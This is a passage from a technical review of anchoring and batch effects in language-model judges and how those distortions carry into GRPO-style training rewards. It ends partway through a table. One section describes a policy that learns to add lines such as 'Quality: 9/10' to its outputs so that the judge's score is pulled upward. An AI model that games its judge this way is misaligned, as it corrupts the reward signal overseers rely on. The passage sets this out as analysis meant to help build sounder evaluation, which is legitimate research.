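A developer could reply that examples are supposed to anchor the judge. Without a summary that experts have scored 3, for example, the judge has to guess what a 3 means. Lail and Markham make a version of this argument, describing a scored example as a way to anchor the judge's scale. On this view, a large shift in the scores may mean that the judge was using the wrong standard before.

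A scored example can calibrate a judge, moving its scores toward those that a trusted reference, such as a panel of experts, would give, or it can anchor the judge, moving its scores toward the example's score regardless of the work's quality. The table compares these effects for a hypothetical judge that scores everything one point too high. In the calibration case, the example corrects the judge's standard, while in the anchoring case it only pulls each score halfway toward its own.

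| Score deserved | No example | Corrected by any example | Pulled toward an example worth 2 | Pulled toward an example worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

The example worth 2 reduces the average error from 1 point to 0.33 because its low score happens to offset the judge's leniency, without teaching the judge anything about the scale. It also halves the gap between the scores for the best and worst work, from 2 points to 1. Better accuracy after adding a single example is therefore not enough to show that the judge is calibrated.

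A better test uses at least two examples that experts have scored correctly at different levels, and shows them to the judge in separate runs. A calibrated judge should give the same work about the same score in both runs, and that score should be closer to the experts'. If the judge's scores rise and fall with the example's score instead, the example is acting as an anchor. The developer needs to change the example along with its score, because labelling the same mediocre summary 4 in one run and 3 in the other would justify more lenient scoring in the first.

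The low-scoring references in Li and colleagues' experiment come close to this test. Each reference matched the description of its level, so all conveyed roughly the same standard, yet three of the judges moved toward the reference's score. This looks like anchoring, although models rather than people had checked the references. The jump in acceptance that Ahmad and colleagues found is also a bias by this test, because it took the judge almost 30 percentage points away from the human rate on NExT-QA.

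Matching the human average isn't enough either. With one of their balanced sets, the judge accepted 55.5% of the NExT-QA answers, close to the annotators' 56.5%. But it wrongly accepted 40 of the 200 answers and wrongly rejected 42, and these errors nearly cancelled out in the average. Checking the judge therefore requires a trusted score for each piece of work.

In other experiments, examples moved individual judgments in the right direction. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini-3-Flash decide whether students' chemistry answers met each criterion in a rubric, and compared its verdicts with human graders'. Five graded examples, chosen to balance the verdicts, raised its accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%. They corrected 54 of 819 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong. The scored drawings in the clock-drawing study also helped GPT-5, mainly with the best drawings. Neither result shows whether a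 different set of correctly scored examples would have produced the same scores.

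## How earlier scores in the context pull later ones

Developers put scored examples in a judge's prompt on purpose, but earlier scores often enter the context as a side effect of how the software works. If an agent revises a research summary after a low score, that score may still be in the prompt when the judge scores the new draft. When a judge scores coverage, accuracy and clarity in one reply, the first two scores are already in the context when it writes the third. Some developers have a judge score many rollouts in one conversation, which avoids resending the rubric but leaves every earlier score in the context. The evaluated text can also contain a rating or an endorsement, and *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that endorsements could reverse judges' choices far more often than repeating an unchanged request did.

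An earlier score can pull the next one toward itself (anchoring) or push it away (contrast). Experiments on judges have found both effects.

### A low score for an earlier attempt

Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the most direct test of anchoring in judges. They wrote 20 tasks, five each in summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and had GPT-5.2 write one answer to each. They asked for answers that were "competent but not exceptional" and regenerated any that were uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges scored the same 20 answers from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance.

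The researchers used three prompts. The first contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The second also told the judge that the answer was a revision. The third added an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a prior score drawn at random from the range below 4. The answers were the same under all three prompts, so a judge unaffected by the added information would give them the same scores.

Each judge scored each text 100 times under each prompt at each of four temperatures, which produced 185,271 valid scores from 192,000 attempts. The table compares the third prompt with the first.

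| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptances (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
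| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Scores fell for seven of the eight judges, though only slightly for two of them. The small increases in acceptances for the last two judges are within the margin of error. A drop in score removes an acceptance only if it crosses the threshold of 4, which is why Qwen2.5-7B lost almost three times as many acceptances as Llama-3.2-3B after a similar average shift.

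Larger models did not reliably give steadier scores. Among the three Llama judges, the smallest model's scores shifted most, but the middle one's shifted less than the largest one's. Temperature made little difference. The type of task mattered more. Scores fell by an average of about 0.3 points for summaries, creative writing and factual answers, but by only 0.05 for code review. All eight judges date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond differently.

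A score near 5 has little room to rise, so random disturbances could look like a downward pull. To check this, Kapetanovic and colleagues looked at the 60 combinations of judge and text whose average score under the first prompt was between 3 and 4.5. Scores still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points.

It is harder to say which part of the record lowered the scores. The third prompt added both a prior score and an attempt number, and calling an answer a fourth attempt suggests that three earlier ones failed. The researchers tried only low prior scores because they were imitating a process in which accepted answers do not come back for revision. The answers were meant to deserve between 3 and 5, so nearly all of the prior scores were too low. Scores would therefore fall whether the judge moved toward the prior score or became harsher after any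 sign of past failure. A prior score of 5 would separate these two explanations, since anchoring should then raise the score.

### Does the size of the prior score matter?

If the judge moves toward the prior score, a 1.0 should lower the new score more than a 3.9 does. A simple model of anchoring is a weighted average:

$$s = (1-w)\,q + w\,a$$

Here $q$ is the score the judge would give without the record, $a$ is the prior score, and $w$ is the weight the judge gives $a$. When $a$ rises by one point, the new score $s$ rises by $w$ points, so $w$ is also the slope of $s$ against $a$.

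Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, using prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. For a piece of creative writing, the average score was 5.00 without a record, 4.80 when the prompt only called the text a revision, and 4.36 with the full record. The probability that the score began with a 5 fell from 0.926 to almost zero, while the probability of a 4 rose from 0.074 to almost one. These probabilities were nearly the same for all four prior scores. The researchers call this a "threshold-like" response, in which including the record changes the score but the number in it hardly matters.

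However, their measure covered only the first digit. An average of 4.36 with a first digit of 4 means the judge was giving decimals, such as 4.2 or 4.5. Those decimals could have risen with the prior score without changing the first digit's probability.

The result was different for a summary, where the researchers measured the slope of the whole score. It was 0.267, so raising the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 raised the new score by almost 0.8 points. The weighted average fits this case well. The summary scored 4.245 without a record, and the four prior scores average 2.475, so a weight of 0.267 predicts a fall of

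$$0.267 \times (4.245 - 2.475) \approx 0.47$$

The actual fall was 0.43, so the number alone could account for the whole shift on this text, without any effect from the attempt number.

With this weight, an agent would get too little credit for improving its work. If its first draft scored 2 and its revision deserved a 4, the judge would give the revision about 3.5, so about a quarter of the improvement would be missing from the reward.

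Each of these experiments used a single text, so they don't establish that either response is typical of GPT-4.1. The researchers also tested three Llama judges on one text each. The smallest showed a weak threshold-like response, and the other two hardly responded to the record.

### Step-by-step reasoning and a warning

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested two common remedies on the same summary. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision records.

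| Instruction | Score without record | Score with record | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 4.245 | 3.817 | −0.429 | 0.267 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.458 | 3.825 | −0.633 | 0.506 |
| Warning | 4.500 | 4.043 | −0.457 | −0.007 |

Neither remedy reduced the total shift. Step-by-step analysis made it larger and nearly doubled the slope, perhaps because a longer reply gave the model more chances to bring in the prior score. With the warning, the size of the prior score no longer mattered, but the model's score still fell by almost half a point. A slope of zero means no anchoring in the weighted average, so the rest of the record, or simply the presence of a score, must have caused this fall.

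The warning also raised the score by about a quarter of a point when there was no record to disregard. An instruction meant to remove one bias can therefore shift the whole scale, so a developer who adds such an instruction partway through a project can no longer compare new scores with old ones.

### Wrong labels from a real classifier

The researchers also tested anchoring on category labels. They used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited, and an older classifier based on Llama-3-8B had labelled 219 correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then judged the same messages.

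The classifier mislabeled 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of them when the prompt left out the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it. Calling the task a revision without giving the label made almost no difference (23.0%). For the other 219 messages, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. GPT-4.1's accuracy then fell from 76.3% to 68.5%, and the share of messages to which it gave that wrong label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%.

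This is clearer evidence of anchoring than the numeric test, because a judge that had only become stricter would not favour whichever wrong label the prompt contained.

The warning did help here, as accuracy on the 219 messages was 74.4% whether or not the prompt included the wrong label. Step-by-step analysis lowered accuracy to 68.0% even without a label, and to 62.6% with one. A remedy that works for one kind of judgment may therefore fail for another, and leaving the old verdict out of the prompt is more dependable than either instruction.

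### Several criteria in one reply

Stureborg and colleagues found an early sign of anchoring within a single reply. They had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. With a correlation that high, the second score adds almost no information to the first, so a rubric with several criteria works much like a rubric with one.

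A high correlation doesn't prove that the first score caused the second. GPT-4 may have based both scores on one overall impression of the summary, known as a halo effect in research on human raters. Good summaries also tend to be good in more than one way, and Stureborg and colleagues accept that the correlation is partly valid. In a second experiment, they moved coherence to later places in the list and measured how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts'. Kendall's tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 when it came second, 0.359 third and 0.368 fourth. The decline suggests that earlier scores interfered with later ones, but it is small.

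Both judges are now several years old. Sunkavalli's newer test also separates the effect of giving scores in the same reply from the judge's general impression of the essay. Six inexpensive judges scored Brazilian student essays on five skills, either in one reply or in five separate calls. Sunkavalli measured how strongly the five scores still correlated after accounting for essay quality and the judge's harshness. The median correlation was 0.31 in a single reply and 0.16 in separate calls, and it was lower in separate calls for five of the six judges.

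Anchoring can't explain the remaining 0.16, because a separate call has no earlier score in its context. Scoring the criteria in the same reply seems to account for roughly the other half, but that half may include effects other than anchoring, since the judge also read all five criteria together.

Human raters have the same problem, possibly to a greater degree. On one set of English essays, the model judges' median correlation was 0.19, while two trained raters had correlations of 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the raters had 0.53 and 0.59. In an earlier comparison, which used different essays for models and people, the problem had looked worse in models, and Sunkavalli considers the question open. Either way, the large gap between GPT-4 and the experts on news summaries is not reliable evidence about current judges.

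In the main experiments of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the language-model judges scored one criterion at a time so that earlier scores would not influence later ones. Sunkavalli's results support that choice.

### Several pieces of work in one conversation

Verdicts on other pieces of work can also change a score. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether code was ready for use or a forum comment was appropriate. Each model saw the item either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers, with 90% of the answers the same. The earlier answers changed the probability of a "no" by about five percentage points on average.

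Earlier answers shifted the model's judgments about twice as much on items where it was already inconsistent as on other items. Five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty, and their place in the conversation didn't matter. A history of mostly "no" answers had about 1.5 times the effect of a history of mostly "yes" answers.

Temkit describes the shift as a move toward the earlier answers, but the paper's formula gives such a move a positive sign, and the reported average is negative. The direction of the effect is therefore less certain than its size.

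Other experiments found contrast, meaning that later judgments moved away from earlier ones. In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026), three judges each accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in a single conversation, and repeated this for 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those right after an acceptance. The other two judges showed a similar pattern.

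Part of this gap would appear even if every proposal had a fixed verdict. After a rejected proposal is judged, the remaining 29 are slightly better on average than the full set, so the next one is more likely to be accepted. With 30 proposals, this can produce a gap of up to 1/29, or about 3.4 points. The measured gap was 6.4 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.9, so there is probably some real contrast, but it may be only half as large as the measured gap.

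A similar effect occurs when models judge whether documents are relevant to a search. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) recounts an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which documents received lower scores if they came after highly relevant ones. This may differ from Temkit's account because a judge with many similar items in its context can compare them, so an average proposal looks better after a poor one. Temkit's items covered varied topics, which made such comparisons less natural. No experiment has tested this explanation.

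A developer may care less about the direction of the pull than about how often the other items in a batch change an item's verdict. *Judged in Company* (2026) gave small open models 2,000 items to judge in batches of 25, then shuffled the items into different batches. For harmful comments and short exam answers, shuffling changed 11% to 22% of the decisions, which was 6.5 to 13.3 percentage points more than renaming the items or rewording the instruction did. For models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, 6% to 15% of decisions changed. Star ratings for reviews, a much easier task, changed only 2.9% to 3.9% of the time.

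The batches barely affected how well the scores separated harmful items from harmless ones or right answers from wrong ones. *Judged in Company* explains this by noting that a small change in score can flip a decision when the item is close to the threshold. A numeric reward should therefore be affected less than an accept-or-reject verdict, provided the code uses the score without applying a threshold.

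Numeric scores can depend heavily on an item's place in the batch. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) compared the scores models gave passages one at a time with the scores they gave the same passages in a batch. GPT-4o's scores were similar in both cases. Claude Sonnet's and Amazon Nova Pro's scores were usually far lower in a batch, except for passages at the very front. Splitting a long list into smaller batches produced a new peak in scores at the start of each batch. If a judge with this bias scored 16 rollouts together, the first would have an advantage unrelated to its quality.

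Shuffling helps only partly. In *Judged in Company*, taking a majority vote over nine orderings of the same batch still left 52% to 60% of the changed decisions, because each item kept the same neighbours. The paper recommends judging ambiguous items one at a time. Storing the model's computations for the shared instructions and reusing them for every item avoids much of the extra computation.

### Why an earlier number changes a later one

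One explanation is that the judge continues the pattern in its context, since a document that records a low score for one draft usually records a similar score for the next. Shaikh and colleagues attribute anchoring to models' ability to pick up patterns from a prompt.

If they are right, an anchor should change the probabilities of many possible answers, and not only make the model copy the number more often. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, measured the probability of every whole percentage from 0 to 100 in six small open models. A higher anchor generally raised the average of the distribution, though by very different amounts. GPT-4.1's response to the creative writing also fits, because its probability moved to the neighbouring digit and not to the prior score.

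Contrast is harder to explain this way, because a model that continued the pattern should be more likely to accept again after an acceptance. Lists of verdicts in real documents may often alternate, but an explanation that allows for both repetition and alternation doesn't predict which way a score will move.

A related explanation is that models learned anchoring from people. Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, trace the biases of language models to biases in their training data. Human graders anchor on earlier scores, and the training data includes their grades and comments. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, because the patterns a model continues come largely from human writing.

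However, the details don't closely match human behaviour. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave gpt-oss-120B anchored questions about general knowledge and about invented quantities. The anchor typically had no effect on the general-knowledge answers, but the model used it as the estimate for invented quantities. People tend to rely partly on the anchor and partly on what they know. Temkit also cites research in which language models leaned toward "no" on yes-or-no questions, while people lean toward "yes".

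In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025), Huang, Bie and colleagues found clear anchoring in 22% to 61% of estimation questions, depending on the model. The two reasoning models had the lowest rates. To look for anchoring inside the model, the researchers took ten anchored questions in Llama-3.1-8B and copied internal values from one run into another to see which ones restored the original answer. For the words in the anchor, only values from before the middle layers mattered, so they concluded that anchoring happens early in the model's processing.

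This doesn't hold for every model. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) used 100 questions and a better control, replacing the irrelevant number with a string of X's of the same length. The pathways that carried the effect were mostly in the early layers of Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of Qwen models.

The Qwen models were also more strongly anchored, which agrees with Kapetanovic and colleagues' experiment, where Qwen2.5-7B's scores fell by 0.233 points while Llama-3.1-8B's barely changed. The best-known evidence for an early-layer effect therefore comes from a model that showed almost no anchoring as a judge. Finding where a model processes an anchor also doesn't explain why the anchor affects the answer.

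### When a prior score deserves weight

A judge might have good reason to use a prior score, even though the shift is a fault under all of these explanations. The prior score is the opinion of a person or model that has already read an earlier version of the work. Judge scores are noisy, and combining two noisy measurements usually gives a better estimate than relying on one. Kapetanovic and colleagues mention research in which seeing earlier scores helped human raters calibrate their own.

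Suppose the judge's own reading of a draft has an error variance of $\sigma^2$. The prior score, taken as an estimate of the current draft's quality, has an error variance of $\tau^2$, which includes whatever the revision changed. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the weight that gives the most accurate estimate is

$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}$$

If the draft hasn't changed and both judges are equally noisy, the best estimate gives the prior score half the weight. GPT-4.1's weight of 0.267 for the summary would be optimal if the prior score's error variance were about 2.7 times GPT-4.1's own. That ratio is plausible when the prior score is for an earlier draft.

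The formula also explains some of the other results. A less certain judge has a larger $\sigma^2$ and should rely more on the prior score, and Temkit found the largest shifts on uncertain items. An anchor was unnecessary when gpt-oss-120B could recall the answer, but it was the only information the model had about an invented quantity. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* suggests that using the anchor in that case may have been rational.

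The compliance experiment allows a numerical check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) derives how far a rational reader should move toward a source's claim. If the source is right with probability $r$, and its errors are spread evenly over the other labels, the reader should multiply the odds of the claimed label by

$$\frac{r}{1-r} \times (n-1)$$

where $n$ is the number of labels. The old classifier was right 49.66% of the time with three labels, so the factor is about 2. The odds that GPT-4.1 would agree with the label in the prompt rose by a factor of 2.3 on the messages that the classifier got wrong, and by 1.8 on the others. GPT-4.1 therefore gave the old label about as much weight as the classifier's accuracy justified.

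GPT-4.1 was also no more accurate than the classifier. Without the old labels, it was right on 215 of the 441 messages, while the classifier was right on 219, so there was little reason for its judgments to disregard those labels.

The experiment looks so damaging partly because every label it supplied was wrong. With the classifier's real labels, GPT-4.1 would correct 23 fewer of the 222 messages that the classifier got wrong. It would make up this loss if seeing the correct label raised its accuracy on the other 219 from 76% to 87%. Doubling the odds of a correct answer would raise that accuracy to about 86%, so the classifier's labels might have left overall accuracy almost unchanged.

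These calculations are rough. GPT-4.1 had no information about the classifier's accuracy, so the close match may be a coincidence. The formula also treats GPT-4.1's and the classifier's mistakes as independent, but GPT-4.1 agreed with about two-thirds of the classifier's errors before it saw any labels, so the labels deserve less weight than the formula gives them.

Tests with random prior scores only partly answer this defence. A random number carries no information about the text, so any weight the judge gives it makes the new score less accurate. But the prompt presented the number as a real score, and the judge had no way to tell it was random. The judge could therefore be misled without being irrational, like a teacher who trusts a forged report card. These tests show how much damage a wrong record can do, but they don't settle whether a judge should use a correct one.

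But some of the shifts are hard to defend as a use of evidence. With the warning in place, a prior score of 1.0 had the same effect as 3.9, although 1.0 indicates a much worse draft. The judges' answers also changed in response to verdicts on unrelated items, which are not evidence about the item being judged.

A fairer test would vary how informative the number is. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, designed such a test for factual estimates, presenting the same number in one prompt as the output of a random-number generator and in another as a value from a reliable reference. A version for judges could attribute the prior score in the record to either a random generator or a panel of experts. A judge that used the score as evidence would ignore the random score and move toward the experts' score.

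Even a well-chosen weight on the earlier score can be wrong for a reward. A reward for a revised summary is supposed to measure the revision, but if the previous score makes up a quarter of the new one, it also rewards or punishes the agent for its earlier draft. A second judgment is also a poor check on the first if it partly repeats it. A developer who wants to use the earlier score can have the judge score the new draft without seeing that score, then average the two in code, using a weight that the developer chooses and applies to every draft.

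## Which distortions survive when scores become a learning signal

Most training algorithms compare a judge's score with other scores before using it, which removes some distortions and magnifies others. A judge that marks everything 20 points too low may do no harm, but an anchor that adds half a point to only some rollouts can change what the policy learns.

### The group-relative advantage

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of rollouts for one task and converts each reward $r_i$ into a group-relative advantage:

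$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose four research summaries receive rewards of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.65 and their standard deviation is 0.112, so the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The training code assigns a rollout's advantage to every token in it, then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, each reward's difference from the mean is zero, and so is the standard deviation. *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge's rubric score as the reward and adds a small constant to the standard deviation, so a uniform group produces zero advantages instead of a division error.

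Researchers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object that the division gives extra weight to tasks whose rewards vary little, such as very easy or very hard ones. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, only subtracts the mean. (It also drops a division by response length, which had weakened the penalty on long wrong answers.)

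*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the objection with eight answers that split seven to one and calls their standard deviation tiny. For right-or-wrong rewards it is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for an even split, so the extra weight is modest. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with such rewards the size of the update is proportional to the group's standard deviation in GRPO and to its square in Dr. GRPO. If the right and wrong answers differ equally in both groups, the even split therefore produces an update 1.5 times as large with GRPO and 2.3 times as large with Dr. GRPO.

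Judge scores can have a very small standard deviation. If seven rollouts receive an 85 and the eighth an 86, the eighth has an advantage of 2.65 and the others −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the eighth had received 100, although a one-point gap could easily be noise. Under Dr. GRPO, the eighth rollout's advantage would be 15 times as large for a 100 as for an 86.

A third method, *DAPO* (2025), keeps the division but discards uniform groups and samples more tasks until the batch is full. When the policy answers correctly with probability $p$, a group of $G$ answers is uniform with probability

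$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

If a model has a probability $p$ of 0.5 of solving a problem, the chance that a group of eight answers is uniform, with every answer getting the same score, is under 1%. But Bay and Yearick calculated a rate of 44% for Llama-3.1-8B on 215,608 maths problems, because the model solved many of them almost always or almost never. In *DAPO*'s experiment, discarding uniform groups was the last of several changes and raised accuracy on a maths competition from 42% to 50%. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this filter removes mostly hard and easy tasks, which narrows training to tasks of medium difficulty.

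The filter is also weak with judge scores because it catches only exact ties, so a group of seven 85s and one 86 passes. Expected scores almost never tie exactly, so a developer who uses them would instead have to discard groups whose standard deviation falls below a small threshold.

The evidence doesn't show which method suits judge scores best. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared GRPO with four variants, including Dr. GRPO but not DAPO, on school maths problems with a 1-billion-parameter model. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs, against 52.6% for standard GRPO, so its average gain was smaller than the gap between its own runs. The rewards in that paper, in *DAPO* and in the experiments of Liu, Chen and colleagues came from checking answers rather than from a judge.

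### A simple model of a distorted score

The effects can be worked out with a formula for the judge's score. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular judge:

$$\text{score}_i = \text{round}(a\,q_i + b + w\,c_i + n_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the quality of rollout $i$. The slope $a$ is below 1 if the judge compresses its scores, and $b$ is a shift that applies to every rollout. An anchor $c_i$ in the judge's context has weight $w$, and $n_i$ is noise. The function "round" moves the result to the nearest favoured value and keeps it within the limits of the scale. This is a simplification, since a real judge's slope and noise may vary along the scale.

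Leaving out the rounding for now, each score differs from the group's mean by

$$a(q_i - \bar q) + w(c_i - \bar c) + (n_i - \bar n)$$

where a bar marks the mean for the group. The shift $b$ has disappeared.

### Shifts and anchors that the whole group shares

If a judge scores every rollout 20 points too low, the group mean also falls by 20 points and the advantages stay the same. The effect of an anchor common to the group, such as one scored example in the rubric, cancels for the same reason. Many of the shifts researchers have measured would therefore do little harm to GRPO, though they would still distort comparisons between runs with different prompts.

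The cancellation doesn't depend on subtracting the group's mean. Let $B$ be a bonus that every possible output $o$ receives, and let $\pi(o)$ be the probability that the policy produces $o$. The bonus contributes, on average,

$$\sum_o \pi(o)\,\nabla \log \pi(o)\,B = B\,\nabla \sum_o \pi(o) = B\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

to the update, as Liu, Chen and colleagues show in their derivation. The probabilities always sum to 1, so a policy can't make all its outputs more likely at once. In a finite sample the bonus does add randomness, which is the practical reason for subtracting a mean.

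This result fails when a shift pushes scores past the top of the scale. Suppose eight summaries deserve scores between 81 and 93 out of 100. A judge that is 20 points too lenient gives all eight a 100, which erases the differences between them. The same shift would have been harmless on a scale without a maximum.

Whether a distortion survives also depends on the formula used to compute advantages. One variant in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* divides by the group's mean instead of its standard deviation. With that variant, if summaries deserve an average of 87, a judge that scores them all 40 points too low would nearly double every advantage.

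### Anchors that differ between rollouts

Suppose eight revised summaries are equally good, but the judge's prompt includes an earlier score of 2 for four of them and 4 for the others. With the anchor weight of 0.267 measured for GPT-4.1 on one summary, the summaries with the earlier score of 4 would score about half a point higher. GRPO would turn this difference into an advantage of +1 for those four and −1 for the rest.

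The effect over many updates depends on what determines the anchor. Without rounding or division, training pushes the policy in the direction

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\text{score}] = a\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[q] + w\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[c]$$

If the policy's behavior doesn't affect the anchor, the last term is zero. For example, when rollouts are placed randomly in a batch, their positions raise some scores and lower others, which slows learning but doesn't push the policy in any consistent direction.

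Anchoring matters when the policy can influence the anchor. For example, a policy might end some of its summaries with "Quality: 9/10". If the judge's scores move even slightly toward that number, these summaries receive slightly higher rewards, and the policy learns to add the line more often. Over a long run, a small anchoring effect of this kind can do more damage than a large random one, because more data reinforces it instead of averaging it out. A developer can prevent much of this by judging each rollout in a fresh prompt with the same examples and no earlier scores, but the judge will still see any numbers in the rollout itself.

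### Compression and noise

Without noise, compressing the scores doesn't change the advantages in GRPO. GRPO divides the differences between scores by their standard deviation, and a slope of 0.3 multiplies both by 0.3. Dr. GRPO skips that division, so its advantages shrink to 0.3 of their former size.

If the judge compresses scores equally on every task, a higher learning rate easily corrects for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Adam, a common training procedure that adjusts for the overall size of updates and would make up most of the difference. Compression that varies between tasks is harder to correct, because under Dr. GRPO the model then learns less from the tasks where the judge compresses most. Some developers also subtract a fixed-weight penalty for drifting from the original model. A slope of 0.3 then has the same effect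 on the trade-off between reward and drift as making the penalty 3.3 times as strong.

Noise spoils the cancellation in GRPO. If quality has standard deviation $\sigma_q$ within the group and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_n$, the correlation between score and quality is

$$\rho = \frac{a\,\sigma_q}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}}$$

With a quality spread of 1 and noise of 0.5, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 for a slope of 1 but only 0.51 for a slope of 0.3. Quality accounts for 80% of the variance in the scores in the first case and 26% in the second. GRPO rescales both groups to the same spread, so the updates are equally large, but most of the second group's update is noise. For two rollouts whose quality differs by 1, the chance that the better one gets the higher score is 92% with a slope of 1 and 66% with a slope of 0.3.

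Averaging repeated judgments reduces the noise, but at a slope of 0.3, restoring the correlation to 0.89 would take about 11 independent calls per rollout. The calculation assumes that the noise stays the same size when the range of scores narrows, so a judge that uses a narrow range but repeats its scores almost exactly could still provide good rewards.

This qualifies the earlier result about shared anchors. If the judge averages its own assessment with the anchor, an anchor weight of 0.267 also lowers the slope to 0.733. The added constant cancels, but the lower slope reduces the correlation from 0.89 to 0.83 if the noise stays the same.

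In the extreme case, all the rollouts are equally good and every difference between their scores is noise. GRPO still gives this group advantages as large as any other group's. Dr. GRPO would give it advantages about 45% as large as those in a group with a quality spread of 1 and no compression. The errors tend to average out over many tasks, but they make each update less reliable.

### Favoured values in a group of eight

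Suppose eight summaries deserve scores of 81, 83, 84, 86, 87, 88, 91 and 93, and the judge rounds each to the nearest ten, producing three 80s and five 90s. The table shows GRPO's advantages for the exact scores, the rounded scores, and the scores from a judge that subtracts 4 points before rounding.

| Score deserved | Advantage if exact | Rounded score | Advantage | Rounded score, judge 4 points harsher | Advantage |
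|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | −1.49 | 80 | −1.29 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 83 | −0.96 | 80 | −1.29 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 84 | −0.70 | 80 | −1.29 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 86 | −0.17 | 90 | +0.77 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 87 | +0.10 | 90 | +0.77 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 88 | +0.36 | 90 | +0.77 | 80 | −0.58 |
| 91 | +1.16 | 90 | +0.77 | 90 | +1.73 |
| 93 | +1.69 | 90 | +0.77 | 90 | +1.73 |

Rounding widens the gap between the summaries that deserve 84 and 86 from 0.53 to 2.07 standard deviations. It also makes 13 of the 28 pairs tie, including the summaries that deserve 86 and 93. The summary that deserves 86 was below average, so the policy should have become slightly less likely to write it, but its advantage is now positive. The rounded scores still have a correlation of 0.81 with the deserved ones, so a respectable correlation is little evidence that individual advantages are accurate.

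The last two columns show why a shared shift no longer cancels. A judge that is 4 points harsher gives six 80s and two 90s, which separates the two best summaries from the rest but no longer separates the middle from the bottom. The correlation is about the same as before (0.82), so the shift changes which differences the policy learns from more than it changes how much the policy can learn.

Compression makes rounding much worse. Suppose the judge multiplies each deserved score by 0.3, adds 60, and rounds to the nearest five. Seven of the summaries then receive an 85, and the best receives a 90. The summaries that deserve 81 and 91 get the same advantage, −0.38. Without compression, the same rounding would produce four different scores and only 7 ties.

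Noise can make rounding less harmful. If noise with a standard deviation of 3 points enters before the judge rounds to tens, a summary that deserves 84 gets an 80 about 63% of the time and a 90 the rest of the time, for an average of 83.7. Summaries that deserve 86 and 93 would both get a 90 without noise, but with it they average 86.3 and 92.5. Over many rollouts the policy would receive roughly the right rewards, though individual comparisons would still be crude.

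Variation between tasks has a similar effect, because the boundary between two favoured values falls at a different place in each group. In this model, clustering mostly raises the number of rollouts that training needs. It is a more serious problem when nearly all the scores land on one value and the judge's noise is too small to move them off it.

### The same scores under other training methods

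The comparison below leaves out anchors that the policy can influence, which are harmful under every method. In the last row, the developer keeps only pairs whose scores differ by some minimum amount.

| Use of the score | Shift shared by all rollouts | Compression shared by all rollouts | Distortion that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Cancels | Cancels without noise | Noise in groups with small differences |
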